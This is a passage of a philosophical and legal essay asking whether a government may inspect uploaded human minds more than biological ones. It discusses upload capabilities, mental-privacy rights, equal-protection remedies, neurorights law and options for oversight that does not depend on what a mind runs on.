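The government's lawyer could concede that the material a mind runs on is no reason to inspect it, and argue that uploads should be inspected because of what they can do. The day after the scan, Mara's upload has no more power than Mara. A year later she might be thinking a hundred times faster on rented computers, alongside five hundred copies of herself. Those abilities would give officials a better reason to fear her than the material she runs on.

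### Speed, copies, editing and teamwork

According to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, uploads might become very powerful because they could run on faster hardware and copy themselves. If both were possible, a single upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers.

Speed gives a person more time to think than her opponents have. An upload who ran a thousand times faster than a living brain could do what felt like a year of searching for flaws in a hospital's software in under nine hours. But speed helps much less with physical work. Mara's virus would grow in its dish at the same rate however fast the virologist thought.

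Somebody who wants to build a weapon usually has to recruit specialists, any of whom might go to the police. An upload with the right knowledge could make copies of herself to do the work instead. The threat of prison might also deter her less if other copies would carry on after the police caught one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share responsibility for what one of them does, much as the law holds an old man responsible for a crime he committed when he was young.

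An upload who could edit her own mind might remove her fear of prison or her sympathy for her victims. Friends of Mara, the person she was copied from, could then no longer vouch for the upload's character based on what they know of Mara. Editing could also make a person safer. Bostrom and Shulman expect digital minds to use it to break addictions and keep promises, but they worry that political movements or employers would press people to edit themselves into extreme loyalty.

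Finally, copies might cooperate unusually well because they start out wanting the same things. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination could help criminal conspiracies, from terrorism to price-fixing. Courts rely on each gang member fearing punishment, which doesn't work if members will sacrifice themselves for the group. A state might have to punish such a group by frustrating its goals, or punish whoever created it. A group spread across several countries could survive anything one government did. However, copies of an ordinary person would not always cooperate this well, and two copies of Mara's upload who both wanted her old job would be rivals.

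### Human motives with greater power

A faithful upload would keep the grudges, loyalties and selfishness of the person she was made from. Most people care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, and even peaceful societies need police and locks. Those protections work partly because no single person is much stronger than everyone else. An upload as decent as her neighbours could be dangerous if she became far more powerful than them and nobody could stop her.

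This worry does not depend on uploads being worse than other people, so it is more convincing than a claim that they are a criminal class. Every dictator so far has been biological, and a biological person who gained the same power would be just as worrying.

### Pilots, gun owners and banks

Societies already scrutinise people and organisations that could do unusual harm. Airline pilots must pass regular medical examinations and flying tests, and recorders capture what they say in the cockpit and how the aircraft moves. British police check the background of anyone who applies for a firearms certificate and ask a doctor for medical information. Bank regulators test whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession, because one bank's failure could hurt millions of people who were never its customers.

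The argument that power justifies scrutiny generalises from such cases. It holds that the more harm someone could do, the more checks the public may impose on her. An upload with five hundred copies could do more harm than most people, so by this argument the public may check her more.

Like junkyard owners, though, these people can end the scrutiny by giving up what prompted it. A pilot who retires can stop taking the tests. An upload could also give up her extra power by running as a single copy at ordinary speed, but under the present rule officials would still inspect her.

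Bostrom and Shulman argue that freedom of speech, thought and reproduction will need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, just as campaign finance laws may restrict the free speech of billionaires and corporations. This comparison supports limiting what a powerful upload does, but not inspecting its mind, because campaign finance laws can cap a billionaire's donations and make him disclose them without letting officials search his thoughts. They also restrict him because he has a great deal of money to spend, so the comparison gives little reason to restrict an upload who thinks at ordinary speed.

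### Watching conduct or reading thoughts

The lawyer could answer that watching conduct is useless when harm happens too quickly to stop. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in France, killing all 150 people on board. Doctors had judged him unfit to work, which he had hidden from the airline. The flight recorders helped investigators explain the crash but could not prevent it.

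European regulators now require airlines to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for them, and to give pilots access to a support programme. So a dangerous power can justify questions about a person's mental state. But pilots choose how to answer those questions, and nobody searches their private memories for signs of despair.

Medicine may offer lawyers a closer precedent. Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014), in *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties*, note that societies already expect drivers with epilepsy or diabetes to take medicine that affects their brains. The legal justification is the danger to other people, not the benefit to the driver. They argue that surgeons and pilots might one day have a duty to take drugs that prevent mistakes from tiredness, if they proved safe and effective. They also observed that international human rights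 law did not yet protect "cognitive liberty", a person's control over her own mind, as it protected the body.

Requiring a driver to take medicine that changes her brain chemistry is a weak precedent for inspecting an upload's thoughts, even though, as the lawyer might say, inspection leaves the thoughts unchanged. The medicine is a condition of driving, so she can refuse it and take the bus, and it reveals nothing about what she thinks. Santoni de Sio and colleagues would consider a duty to take drugs at least in emergencies when a tired surgeon could neither nap nor hand over to another surgeon. By the same reasoning, officials should try limiting an upload's speed, copying and access to laboratories before they read her mind.

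These outer measures would often work better too. Extra speed and extra copies both use computing power, which officials can measure without inspecting a mind. A virologist who wants to release a virus has to get into a laboratory, whether she is uploaded or biological. Inspecting thoughts might still be worth considering for someone who could cause a catastrophe before any outward sign appeared. Even then, it may be safer to make sure nobody has such power alone. The US military, for example, requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon.

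### An invented society of one million

Mara's government might say that inspecting uploads is a practical way to find the people with dangerous abilities. How well this works depends on who has those abilities. Nobody has real figures, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a society has one million people, 100,000 of them uploads. Among the uploads, 20,000 have a dangerous ability because they run very fast or have many copies. The other 80,000 live at ordinary speed and do ordinary jobs. Another 9,000 biological people have the same ability because they control powerful tools, such as a well-equipped laboratory or a large number of AI programs. Very few of these 29,000 people mean any harm.

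Under a substrate-based rule, officials inspect all 100,000 uploads, four out of five of whom lack the ability. They also miss the 9,000 biological people who have it, nearly a third of everyone with the ability. Under a capability-based rule, which selects people for inspection by what they are able to do, officials who made no mistakes would inspect only the 29,000 people with the ability. Real officials would make mistakes, so the last row of the table is based on officials missing 10 percent of the people with the ability and wrongly selecting 2 percent of those without it.

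| Rule | People inspected | Inspected but lack the ability | Have the ability but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate-based | 100,000 | 80,000 | 9,000 |
| Capability-based, no mistakes | 29,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability-based, with mistakes | 45,520 | 19,420 | 2,900 |

Even a fairly poor test of ability would beat the substrate-based rule. If officials used a test that let them find more than 69 percent of the people with the ability and wrongly select fewer than 8 percent of everyone else, they would do better on both measures.

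The substrate-based rule would look better with different invented numbers. If 95,000 uploads had the ability and no biological person did, officials who inspected every upload would miss nobody with the ability and needlessly inspect only 5,000 people. Something like this could happen if employers paid much more for fast uploads and nearly all uploads upgraded. But officials would still lose little by using a good test of ability instead, because they would inspect almost the same people and spare the remaining 5,000.

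### Power that an upload could buy in minutes

The lawyer's best reply is that an upload's abilities can change very quickly. One of the 80,000 harmless uploads could rent a thousand computers and make a thousand copies of herself within hours, whereas a biological person usually needs years to train or build an organisation. On this view, officials are right to treat every upload as if she already had the ability, because she could quickly buy it.

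Sending an uploaded mind to another computer may take longer than minutes. Transferring even the simpler emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap in ten minutes would require a connection that carried over 13 terabytes per second. Future computers may make this easy, however, so transfer time alone does not answer the reply.

One answer is that monthly inspection would not solve the problem either. An upload who rented the computers the day after a snapshot would have 29 days before the next one, which would feel like nearly 80 years at a thousand times normal speed. To catch a sudden change, officials would have to monitor sales of computing power. Gun laws work similarly. Many people could become much more dangerous in an afternoon by buying a gun, and governments check buyers instead of searching the homes of everyone who might buy one.

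How close a person is to gaining power also matters. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this when considering whether an AI's potential strengthens its moral claims. They say a boulder has no relevant potential to become a superintelligence merely because some technology could turn it into one. An AI that would need a small increase in computing power has more potential than one that would need an enormous increase, and an AI that needs only the removal of a safety limit has more still.

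The same scale could apply to uploads. One whose host limits her to a single copy at ordinary speed is far from having the ability, while one who owns a building full of idle computers is very close. Officials could reasonably treat the second upload, but not the first, as if she already had it. Bostrom and Shulman also think that an AI with high potential may deserve additional moral consideration, so closeness to power would be an odd reason for respecting an upload less.

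The reply still has some merit in two situations. An upload could steal computing power, leaving no record of a sale, and use it to run more copies of herself, which a biological hacker could not do. She could also edit her mind without buying anything. The risk of theft is a reason to strengthen security on large computers. Editing is harder to manage from outside, though a host could log changes to her files without recording her thoughts.

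Measuring ability is a separate difficulty. An upload's speed and number of copies are easy to measure, probably easier than a biological person's talents, but expertise is harder. The most dangerous thing about Mara's upload on her first day is her knowledge of the virus, and Mara has exactly the same knowledge.

### Do greater abilities change a person's rights?

The argument so far depends on powerful people keeping the same basic rights as everyone else, and on officials needing a special reason to intrude on them. A defender of inspection might reply that a being with greatly expanded abilities is no longer the kind of person those rights were designed for. Philosophers have debated a similar question about people whose abilities are enhanced by drugs, genetic changes or implants.

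Much of this debate starts from Allen Buchanan's *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable by them has the full moral status of a person. Reasoning better than that does not raise their status, just as a brilliant citizen today has no higher status than an average one. Buchanan would therefore expect improvements to produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". On his view, Mara's upload would keep the same status at any speed.

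Agar replies that there could be a higher threshold. A language school puts students with a range of abilities in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves to the advanced one. Everyone alive today might likewise fall within one band of moral status, while beings whose minds differ far more from ours might belong to a higher one. Agar thinks ordinary people could not properly describe what would qualify a being for the higher band, because anyone who understood the necessary kind of reasoning would be able to do it. He concludes that such beings are possible and that it would be wrong to risk creating them, since their needs would take precedence over ours. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further, arguing that philosophers who base moral status on respect are committed to giving radically enhanced people a higher status.

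Agar also describes Jeff McMahan's view that some people can have stronger protection against being sacrificed than others. McMahan thinks it could be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop its reactor from destroying a town, so even ordinary people's protection has limits. A being with a higher status might have stronger protection, so it could be wrong to sacrifice her to save the same number of people.

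None of these views justifies Mara's government in inspecting uploads more than biological humans. If Buchanan is right, an upgraded upload has as strong a claim to privacy as Mara, and if Agar or McMahan is right, a sufficiently upgraded one might have a stronger claim. Speed alone would probably not give an upload the higher moral status Agar describes, because a faster upload would do the same kind of reasoning as Mara in less time.

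Gray (2020), however, argues in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* that moral status depends on vulnerability. Radically enhanced people could control their moods and reduce their pain directly, so they would be less vulnerable than ordinary people and have a lower status. An upload could switch off her distress about being inspected in this way only if she controlled her own files, and officials or her host might be able to change or delete them. Chomanski's comparison of emulations with very small children fits most uploads better. Even if an upload could switch off her distress, officials would still read her friends' secrets.

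Equal status does not guarantee identical rights. In Gray's account, Buchanan mainly worries that enhanced people might gain a richer set of rights than everyone else because they could cooperate in ways that others could not. Buchanan compares this to a game of bridge, whose players may exclude people who can only play Go Fish. Daniel Wikler, quoted by the blog Overcoming Bias, similarly asks whether enhancing some people's intelligence would undermine other citizens' claim to equality. Both writers worry about what the unenhanced would lose. A biological majority that took away uploads' privacy because of their abilities would be endorsing a principle that much cleverer uploads could later use against it.

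### Do greater abilities create new duties?

A more promising idea is that ability changes what a person owes to others. *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion* (Gordon, 2024) discusses an example by Vanessa Carbonell. A man collapses on a railway platform, and the only bystander has no duty to resuscitate him because she does not know how. That day she takes a course in resuscitation, and when another man collapses on her way home, she has a duty to try. Her new ability has given her a duty, but it has not taken away any of her rights.

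An upload who makes five hundred copies might likewise have to register them, keep them out of laboratories unless they were licensed, and let inspectors check how much computing power she was using. These duties would restrict what she did with her new ability. A duty to open her memories would be much harder to justify, because most of what officials would find there has nothing to do with having copies. If the restrictions were expensive and mainly protected other people, the public might also owe her compensation, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest for misaligned AIs that society restricts for its own safety.

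Gordon notes that the general public may not share the philosophers' view. In preliminary survey research, people did not see an obvious link between taking drugs that improve the mind and having greater responsibility. This may be because they do not regard artificially acquired abilities as really belonging to the person, but Gordon doubts that this is a good reason. Other philosophers have changed Carbonell's example so that the bystander buys a phone app that times the chest compressions instead of taking a course, and they argue that she would have the same duty.

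If the duty is the same whether the ability comes from training or from an app, it should also be the same whether a person's power comes from the computer her mind runs on or from tools she controls. In the invented society, the 9,000 biological people with powerful tools would then have the same duties as the 20,000 powerful uploads, and the other 80,000 uploads would have none of those duties.

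## Would equal treatment require reading biological brains too?

Mara's government could end the unequal treatment by searching Mara's mind too, without giving her upload any privacy. This is called levelling down, because everyone gets the worse treatment. The government could instead level up by searching neither woman's mind, which would give everyone the better treatment.

The government of Mara's country could level down in two ways. It could make every citizen sit in a scanner while software tried to decode their brain activity. Or, since the clinic can copy a living brain safely, the government could demand a full scan of everyone and search the copies as it now searches the upload's snapshots.

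### Would inspecting Mara help her upload?

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the best-known objection to levelling down. Some egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) considers a world where some people have good eyesight and others are partly blind. The egalitarian view implies that it would be in one way better if everyone became completely blind, even though everyone would be worse off. Parfit thinks the objection has "considerable force" but is not decisive, because it isn't absurd to see something good in equality even then.

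Inspecting Mara seems to be a case of levelling down, since she would lose her privacy and the upload would get none back. A moderate egalitarian can say that the change would be worse overall because it would harm Mara and help nobody. Parfit replies that it is still implausible to call the change better in any way at all. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection.

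Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, which holds that the worse off someone is, the stronger the reasons to help her. He compares this to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb, whether or not anyone is below them. On this view, the upload needs protection because she has so little privacy, and taking privacy away from the biological Mara would not help the upload.

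However, Parfit was writing about how well off people are, while Mara's upload is complaining about how her government treats her. In an earlier lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) sets aside equality before the law as important but not his subject. He also describes a second kind of egalitarian, the deontic egalitarian, who objects to unfair treatment and not to unequal outcomes as such. Like Anderson, a deontic egalitarian would object to the government's decision to search only uploads, not to the fact that computers are easier to read than brains.

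The lecture also distinguishes comparative justice, which concerns whether a person gets the same treatment as others, from non-comparative justice, which concerns whether she gets what she deserves regardless of how others are treated. A government that treated everyone equally unjustly would commit no comparative injustice, but it would still wrong each of them. If searching an innocent person's memories is wrong in itself, then searching Mara's too would remove her upload's complaint about unequal treatment, but both of them would have a complaint about being searched.

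The upload might still gain something from levelling down. A political party led by uploads, for example, would no longer be at a disadvantage if officials could read its rivals' plans too. But she might gain more from the threat of levelling down. In *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), Justice Robert Jackson of the U.S. Supreme Court argued that the best practical protection against arbitrary government is to make officials impose on everyone whatever they want to impose on a minority, because officials who can pick a few targets escape the anger of voters. If Mara's neighbours learned that the inspections would soon include them, they would probably demand strict limits or an end to the inspections.

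### How a court would choose

American judges can cure a violation of the constitutional right to equal protection by levelling up or levelling down, and they have had to choose between the two, as Dorf on Law's *Equal Protection and Leveling Down as Schadenfreude* (2017) explains.

Robert Mathews retired from the US Postal Service in 1977 and applied for a husband's benefit under his wife's Social Security record. Officials agreed that he was entitled to $153.30 a month, then cancelled all of it because he had a government pension of $573. A woman in his position would have kept the money. Congress had also provided that if a court struck down this exception, nobody would benefit from it, so Mathews could win his case and still receive nothing.

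In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court let Mathews sue anyway. The justices reasoned that he was claiming a right to equal treatment rather than to money, so a court could satisfy the claim either by extending the benefit to men or by withdrawing it from women. They added that discrimination can injure people by marking them as less worthy members of the political community, even when no money is at stake. Mathews still lost, because the justices accepted that Congress had made the temporary exception to protect people who had planned their retirement under the old rules. Under the Court's reasoning about who may sue, the upload could sue her government even if the only possible result was that officials inspected Mara too.

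Luis Morales-Santana won his argument but did not get the citizenship he wanted. He was born in the Dominican Republic to unmarried parents. His father, an American citizen, had left Puerto Rico 20 days before turning 19, and so fell 20 days short of the time on US territory that the law required before a father could pass on his citizenship. An unmarried American mother needed only one continuous year. Morales-Santana had lived in the United States since he was 13, and when the government tried to deport him, he claimed citizenship through his father.

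In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it was unconstitutional to treat unmarried mothers and fathers differently in passing on citizenship. Instead of extending the mothers' one-year rule to fathers, the Court told the government to apply the longer requirement, by then five years, to the future children of unmarried mothers. Vlahoplus's *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2019) calls this a "mean remedy". Take Care's *Morales-Santana and the Mean Remedy* objects that it will leave more children without any citizenship, because some countries do not let a mother pass on hers.

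The justices chose the remedy by asking what Congress would have done if it had known its law was unconstitutional. They said courts should usually extend a benefit to the people excluded from it, as earlier courts had done with food stamps and payments to military spouses. In those cases an exception excluded a few people from a general benefit, but in this case the exception favoured a few, so striking it out left everyone under the stricter general rule. The justices also considered how strongly Congress was committed to the general rule and how much disruption each remedy would cause.

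If a court in Mara's country used the same method, the government could influence the remedy through the way it drafted the statute. If the law protected everyone's thoughts except those of digital persons, striking out the exception would give the upload Mara's privacy, but if the law let officials search any mind except a biological one, striking out the exception would expose Mara. Judges would also consider what the legislators would have wanted. Legislators who depended on biological voters would probably rather have officials inspect nobody than inspect their voters, though a frightened parliament might choose differently.

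This method depends on what a legislature wants, so it cannot show which remedy is fairer. Other rights may rule out levelling down, though. If Mara were American, the Fourth Amendment would protect her from unreasonable searches however the government treated her upload. Equality requires only that the two women have the same protection, so the case for strong protection has to rest on other grounds.

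### Arguments for inspecting everyone

A defender of levelling down could argue from fairness. If searching minds keeps the public safe, the whole public benefits, and uploads should not bear the burden alone. Similarly, countries call jurors from across a district, not just from among those who live nearest the courthouse. Jury service is a fair way to share a burden that somebody has to bear, but the comparison cannot show that anybody's mind needs to be searched.

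To show that, a defender would need to identify a danger that biological people pose as much as uploads do. Bostrom describes one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn useful inventions and some harmful ones, but not yet a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point draw one, unless governments become far better at preventing crime, at cooperating, or both. He regards the question as open but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

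His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that harsh punishments would not be enough, because more than one person in a million would plausibly destroy a city whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Any of them could be biological, and having hands would make the assembly easier for them than for an upload.

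Bostrom then imagines what preventing every such attack would take. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the pictures and can question the wearer or send a police unit. He calculates that at a cost of about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the world for less than 1 percent of global income. He lists serious dangers, including despots who could use it against rebels, and gives no overall verdict on whether to build it. He later told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

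The tag records what people do, not their brain activity. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to read brains only if a dangerous plan would show up only in someone's thoughts until it was too late. That would be rare, since a bomb-maker has to handle the glass and metal, and a virologist needs a laboratory. A tag on Mara and a record of her upload's commands would reveal the same kinds of preparation. If the hypothesis is true, it supports watching both women's conduct closely, which would greatly and equally reduce their freedom.

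Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu make a related argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They observe that it is much easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. As scientific knowledge spreads, small groups will be able to do enormous harm, while human morality evolved for life in small communities and has not kept up. They argue that citizens of liberal democracies may therefore have to accept more surveillance and less privacy. More distinctively, they propose looking for drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and just.

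Like Bostrom, they are concerned in the book with watching what people do. They come closest to universal brain reading in a separate article from the same year, *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine*, where they imagine a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intentions and changes the intentions of anyone about to commit a terrible crime. They use this thought experiment to ask how much freedom people would lose and whether the loss might be worthwhile, and do not present it as a policy for any existing government. None of these authors asks a state to inspect its citizens' brains, so anyone who cites them in favour of doing so has to add the step from watching conduct to reading thoughts.

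### Arguments against inspecting everyone

Officials can copy the upload's files while she works, but they would have to do something to Mara's body to read her brain. With today's scanners, she would have to lie still for hours, and she could ruin the images by moving her tongue. Officials would therefore need to restrain her or punish her for not cooperating. They might mistake wandering attention for resistance and punish her for that too.

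American judges have treated this kind of compulsion as more serious than taking a physical sample. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court let police take blood from a suspected drunk driver, but said that forcing someone to take a test that judged guilt from bodily responses would violate the spirit of the right against self-incrimination. That reasoning should help the upload too, since a decoded snapshot also makes a person reveal her own guilt.

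Compulsory scanning would also be expensive and inaccurate. Sixteen hours in an fMRI scanner would cost far more than Bostrom's $140, and even a decoder much better than today's would flag mostly innocent people. These objections might weaken as the technology improves. The safe whole-brain scan at Mara's clinic would mostly solve the problem of cooperation, and a copy of Mara would be no harder to search than her upload.

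A more lasting objection is that levelling down would leave nobody with a place free from surveillance. Bostrom warns that people who believe everything they say and do is on record may become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Someone wearing the tag he describes could still wonder silently whether her government was lying. If officials read thoughts too, she would have reason not to ask herself the question. People often consider an idea to find out why they reject it, which would be unwise if officials were monitoring their thoughts.

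Reading biological brains too could also make the inspections much harder to stop. Under the present rule, Mara can organise a campaign for her upload's rights without officials knowing what she plans to do next. If officials read every mind, they would know who meant to vote against them and who was thinking of leaking their secrets. Jackson's argument works best before the inspections begin, while voters can still object safely. The inspections would also be equal only if they included ministers, judges and the inspectors themselves, since exempting them would still leave a privileged class, though a smaller one.

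Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Brain Privacy, Intimacy, and Authenticity* that a complete lack of brain privacy might undermine neither intimacy nor authenticity. This challenges the common views that intimacy depends on choosing what to reveal to whom, and that nobody can have an authentic inner life under constant observation. Even if he is right, his conclusion gives Mara's government little support. Two friends who could see each other's thoughts might stay close because each would know as much as the other. But an official who reads Mara's mind while she knows nothing of his gains power over her, whatever happens to her friendships.

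### Is the privacy of the skull a right?

The government's lawyer might say that biological people have no right to the privacy they now have. Their thoughts have stayed secret because officials lacked the tools to read them, and nobody decided that thoughts should be secret. On this view, the upload has lost nothing she was owed, and Mara has been lucky to keep her thoughts private.

The opposite idea is at least as old as a masque that John Milton wrote in 1634. Scientific American's *Do We Have a Right to Mental Privacy and Cognitive Liberty?* recalls its heroine, who is stuck in an enchanted chair and tells her captor, "Thou canst not touch the freedom of my mind". Her confidence rested partly on the fact that the chair could not reach her thoughts. The bioethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno have since proposed a human right that would apply even when technology can. Discover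 summarises it as a right not to have others read your brain activity without your informed consent.

Ryberg (2016), in *Neuroscience, Mind Reading and Mental Privacy*, doubts that anyone has explained what a moral right to mental privacy would be. He points out that people read one another's minds all day by noticing faces, voices and behaviour, often against the other person's wishes, and that this is usually harmless. Anyone who thinks involuntary brain reading violates such a right therefore has to explain how it differs from this everyday mind reading.

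Ryberg rejects the suggestion that a scanner reaches the mind directly, because researchers infer thoughts from a scan through several technical and theoretical steps, much as a friend infers them from a frown. Greater reliability does not explain the difference between scanning and ordinary observation either, since scanners often get things wrong and ordinary observers are sometimes nearly certain. For example, someone who has just watched a woman eat a biscuit and then hears her deny it knows that she is lying.

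A better suggestion is that people can control their faces but not their brain scans. But Ryberg points out that people cannot help blushing or trembling, and that a person in a scanner can spoil the recording or choose what to think about. He also considers whether the wrong lies in how much a scanner could reveal. Somebody would then have to decide how much is too much, he says, and it would seem arbitrary to allow two minutes of mind reading but forbid two and a half.

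Ryberg leaves open whether forced brain reading is acceptable, since it might be wrong for reasons other than mental privacy, such as a right to control one's own body. He also leaves open whether someone could define a right to mental privacy, and he invites readers who have a proposal to publish it.

His objection about amounts is the easiest to answer. Many sound rules draw a somewhat arbitrary line across a continuum. Nobody can show that driving at 51 kilometres an hour through a village is wrong and driving at 50 is not, but driving at 150 is clearly wrong. A right could likewise forbid extreme cases and leave borderline cases to judges.

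Other philosophers have responded to the comparison with everyday mind reading. *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy* criticises several sceptical positions, but also suggests that even if brain data are unique, protecting people from misuse of those data may not require new strategies. *Neurorights, Mental Privacy, and Mind Reading* compares natural, digital and neurotechnological methods of mind reading and finds that they pose similar threats to privacy. Its author, like Ryberg, sees brain scanners as less exceptional than their critics suppose, but concludes that the law should protect people from more kinds of mind reading, including digital methods.

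Ryberg was writing about brain scanners, and his argument is much weaker when applied to uploads. A snapshot of an upload contains memories that no friend could guess, and the upload cannot hide them by thinking of something else. If the amount of information exposed and a person's control over it matter at all, uploads have the strongest claim to legal protection, yet they are the ones the government has chosen to inspect.

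Even if the skull's privacy began as an accident, the law may have reason to preserve it. Walls were not built to block heat sensors either, but in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) the Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant before pointing a thermal camera at a man's house to find out whether he was growing marijuana under hot lamps. The Court wanted to preserve the degree of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was written, whatever devices the police acquired. The same reasoning would protect Mara's skull. It would help her upload less, because digital people did not exist in the eighteenth century and so had no privacy to preserve, although the upload remembers living in the same house and the same skull as Mara.

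### Existing practice and law

No country requires brain monitoring for its whole population, but courts and employers already use it on some people. Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues, in *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law*, report that criminal justice systems in Slovenia, Italy, England and Wales, and the Netherlands have used brain-reading technologies, typically to help decide whether someone was guilty, was legally responsible or might reoffend. They then consider whether European human rights law could allow such methods against a person's will.

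Mining and trucking companies have used SmartCap, a band with EEG sensors that fits inside a hat and warns when the wearer is becoming drowsy. In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that factory workers in Hangzhou were wearing caps with sensors meant to detect signs of anxiety or anger, and that managers used the results to adjust the pace of work and the length of breaks. Detecting sleepiness is much easier than decoding a sentence, and a tired truck driver is a danger to other people. But a worker who can lose her job for refusing the cap has not consented very freely.

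The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 restricts a cruder kind of inspection in the United States. Most private employers may not require or even ask their workers to take a lie detector test. The ban also covers similar devices used to judge honesty, so it probably includes a brain scanner used for that purpose, but not a cap that measures tiredness. The Act makes exceptions for some security and drug companies and for certain theft investigations. It also exempts federal, state and local governments, so it would not stop Mara's government from testing its own staff.

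Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment also directs legislators to protect brain activity and information obtained from it. The first major case was brought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. He had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv, and complained that the company stored his recordings on its own servers and would not let him export them unless he paid for a licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled in his favour, ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Because the case concerned a company and a willing customer, it did not settle whether the Chilean state could ever compel a scan.

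In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using workers' brain data to monitor their productivity or build profiles of them.

These protections were written for people with brains and, read literally, might not cover uploads. The Chilean amendment and the right that Ienca and Andorno propose both refer to brain activity. A government could pass strong laws of this kind, forbidding anyone to scan Mara without her consent, and keep reading her upload's files every month. To protect both women, legislators would have to refer to a person's thoughts and memories, wherever they are stored.

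### What equality demands

Equal treatment requires Mara's government to apply the same standard before it searches either mind. If officials would need evidence of a crime and a judge's warrant to put Mara in a scanner, they should need both to decode her upload's snapshot. If they think a general fear of virologists justifies searching the upload, they should accept that it also justifies searching Mara.

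Equal treatment allows some searches to reveal more than others. Police with a warrant will learn more from searching a diarist's home than the home of someone who doesn't keep a diary, and this does not make diarists second-class citizens. But a snapshot contains so much that an ordinary warrant would protect the upload far less than it protects Mara. A judge might have to limit the search to one subject and a few days, and forbid officials to keep anything else.

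Equal treatment does not require officials to read Mara's brain just because they have read her upload's. If police search one house without a good reason, searching the rest of the street does not correct the wrong. When a search is wrong in itself, the only remedy that removes both the wrong and the inequality is to give those searched the same protection as everyone else.

The hardest case would be a grave danger that only reading minds could prevent, after the government had tried methods that watch everyone's conduct on equal terms. If biological people were as likely to cause the disaster and officials could safely scan them, equality would be a reason to scan them too. If officials had no way to scan biological people, they might have to inspect only uploads for a time. Governments sometimes burden a few people because of where they happen to be, as when they take land for a railway,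 and they normally pay the owners. On the same principle, they would owe uploads compensation, along with a date on which the inspections would end. Money would be a poor substitute for a secret ballot or for being able to keep a friend's secrets, so even a justified inspection would leave uploads with a complaint that the government could only partly answer.

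## Can oversight be designed so that it does not depend on what a mind runs on?

A government that holds both Maras to one standard still has to stop people from releasing viruses or imprisoning stolen copies of uploads. It could do this without any rule that mentions uploads. It could monitor a few risky activities no matter who carries them out, search only people it has evidence against, use an inspector that forgets what it sees, or help uploads guard their own minds. Each of these policies would treat the two women more equally than monthly inspections do, but none would leave them in exactly the same position.

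### Watching what everyone buys and uses

Boundary monitoring could cover a short list of things a dangerous project needs. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would report unusual orders. Laboratories would log everyone who opened a freezer of viruses or sent instructions to the lab's robots, and owners of large computers would report customers who rented a lot of processing power. An agency would compare the reports and investigate anything alarming. Both Maras would appear in the same records for the same reasons. Officials would look at what people can do, which is a better guide to danger than what their minds run on.

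The list would have to stay short to protect people's privacy. Staff at AI companies, quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, say that card payments leave a timestamped record of nearly every purchase Americans make, and that the government can often buy profiles of people's behaviour without a warrant. These records are hard to combine today, but the staff warn that AI could join them with location history and face recognition in real time. A government that did this to everybody would treat the two women equally but leave neither with much privacy. Insiders could also abuse the system. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* gives the example of someone with access to police records who wants to know what his ex-girlfriends are doing. He would learn much less if the system recorded only virus orders.

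Boundary monitoring would miss plans nobody had acted on yet, and most harm that happens entirely inside a computer. Suppose a man buys a server, installs a stolen copy of Mara's upload and torments her. He orders no chemicals and enters no laboratory, and his prisoner cannot send a message. The only outward signs are the electricity and processing power he uses, and these might look the same if he were making an animated film. Chomanski suggests that energy use might help expose secret emulation laboratories, and that a project with many staff would be hard to hide. Both clues would become less useful as computers improved and one person could run a mind on cheap equipment. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

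The man with the server is biological, and biological Mara could commit the same crime. So the need to find prisoners is a reason to check computers that could hold a mind, whoever owns them.

Suppliers and honest researchers would bear most of the burden, in paperwork and delays. The upload would bear slightly more than Mara, because everything the upload does outside her own mind passes through a channel that somebody could record, while Mara can talk to a friend in a park. The upload also needs a lot of computing to stay alive, so a careless limit on heavy computer use could flag her simply because she is awake. Legislators could fix this by exempting one mind running at ordinary speed, and could leave conversations off the list.

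### Searching only suspects

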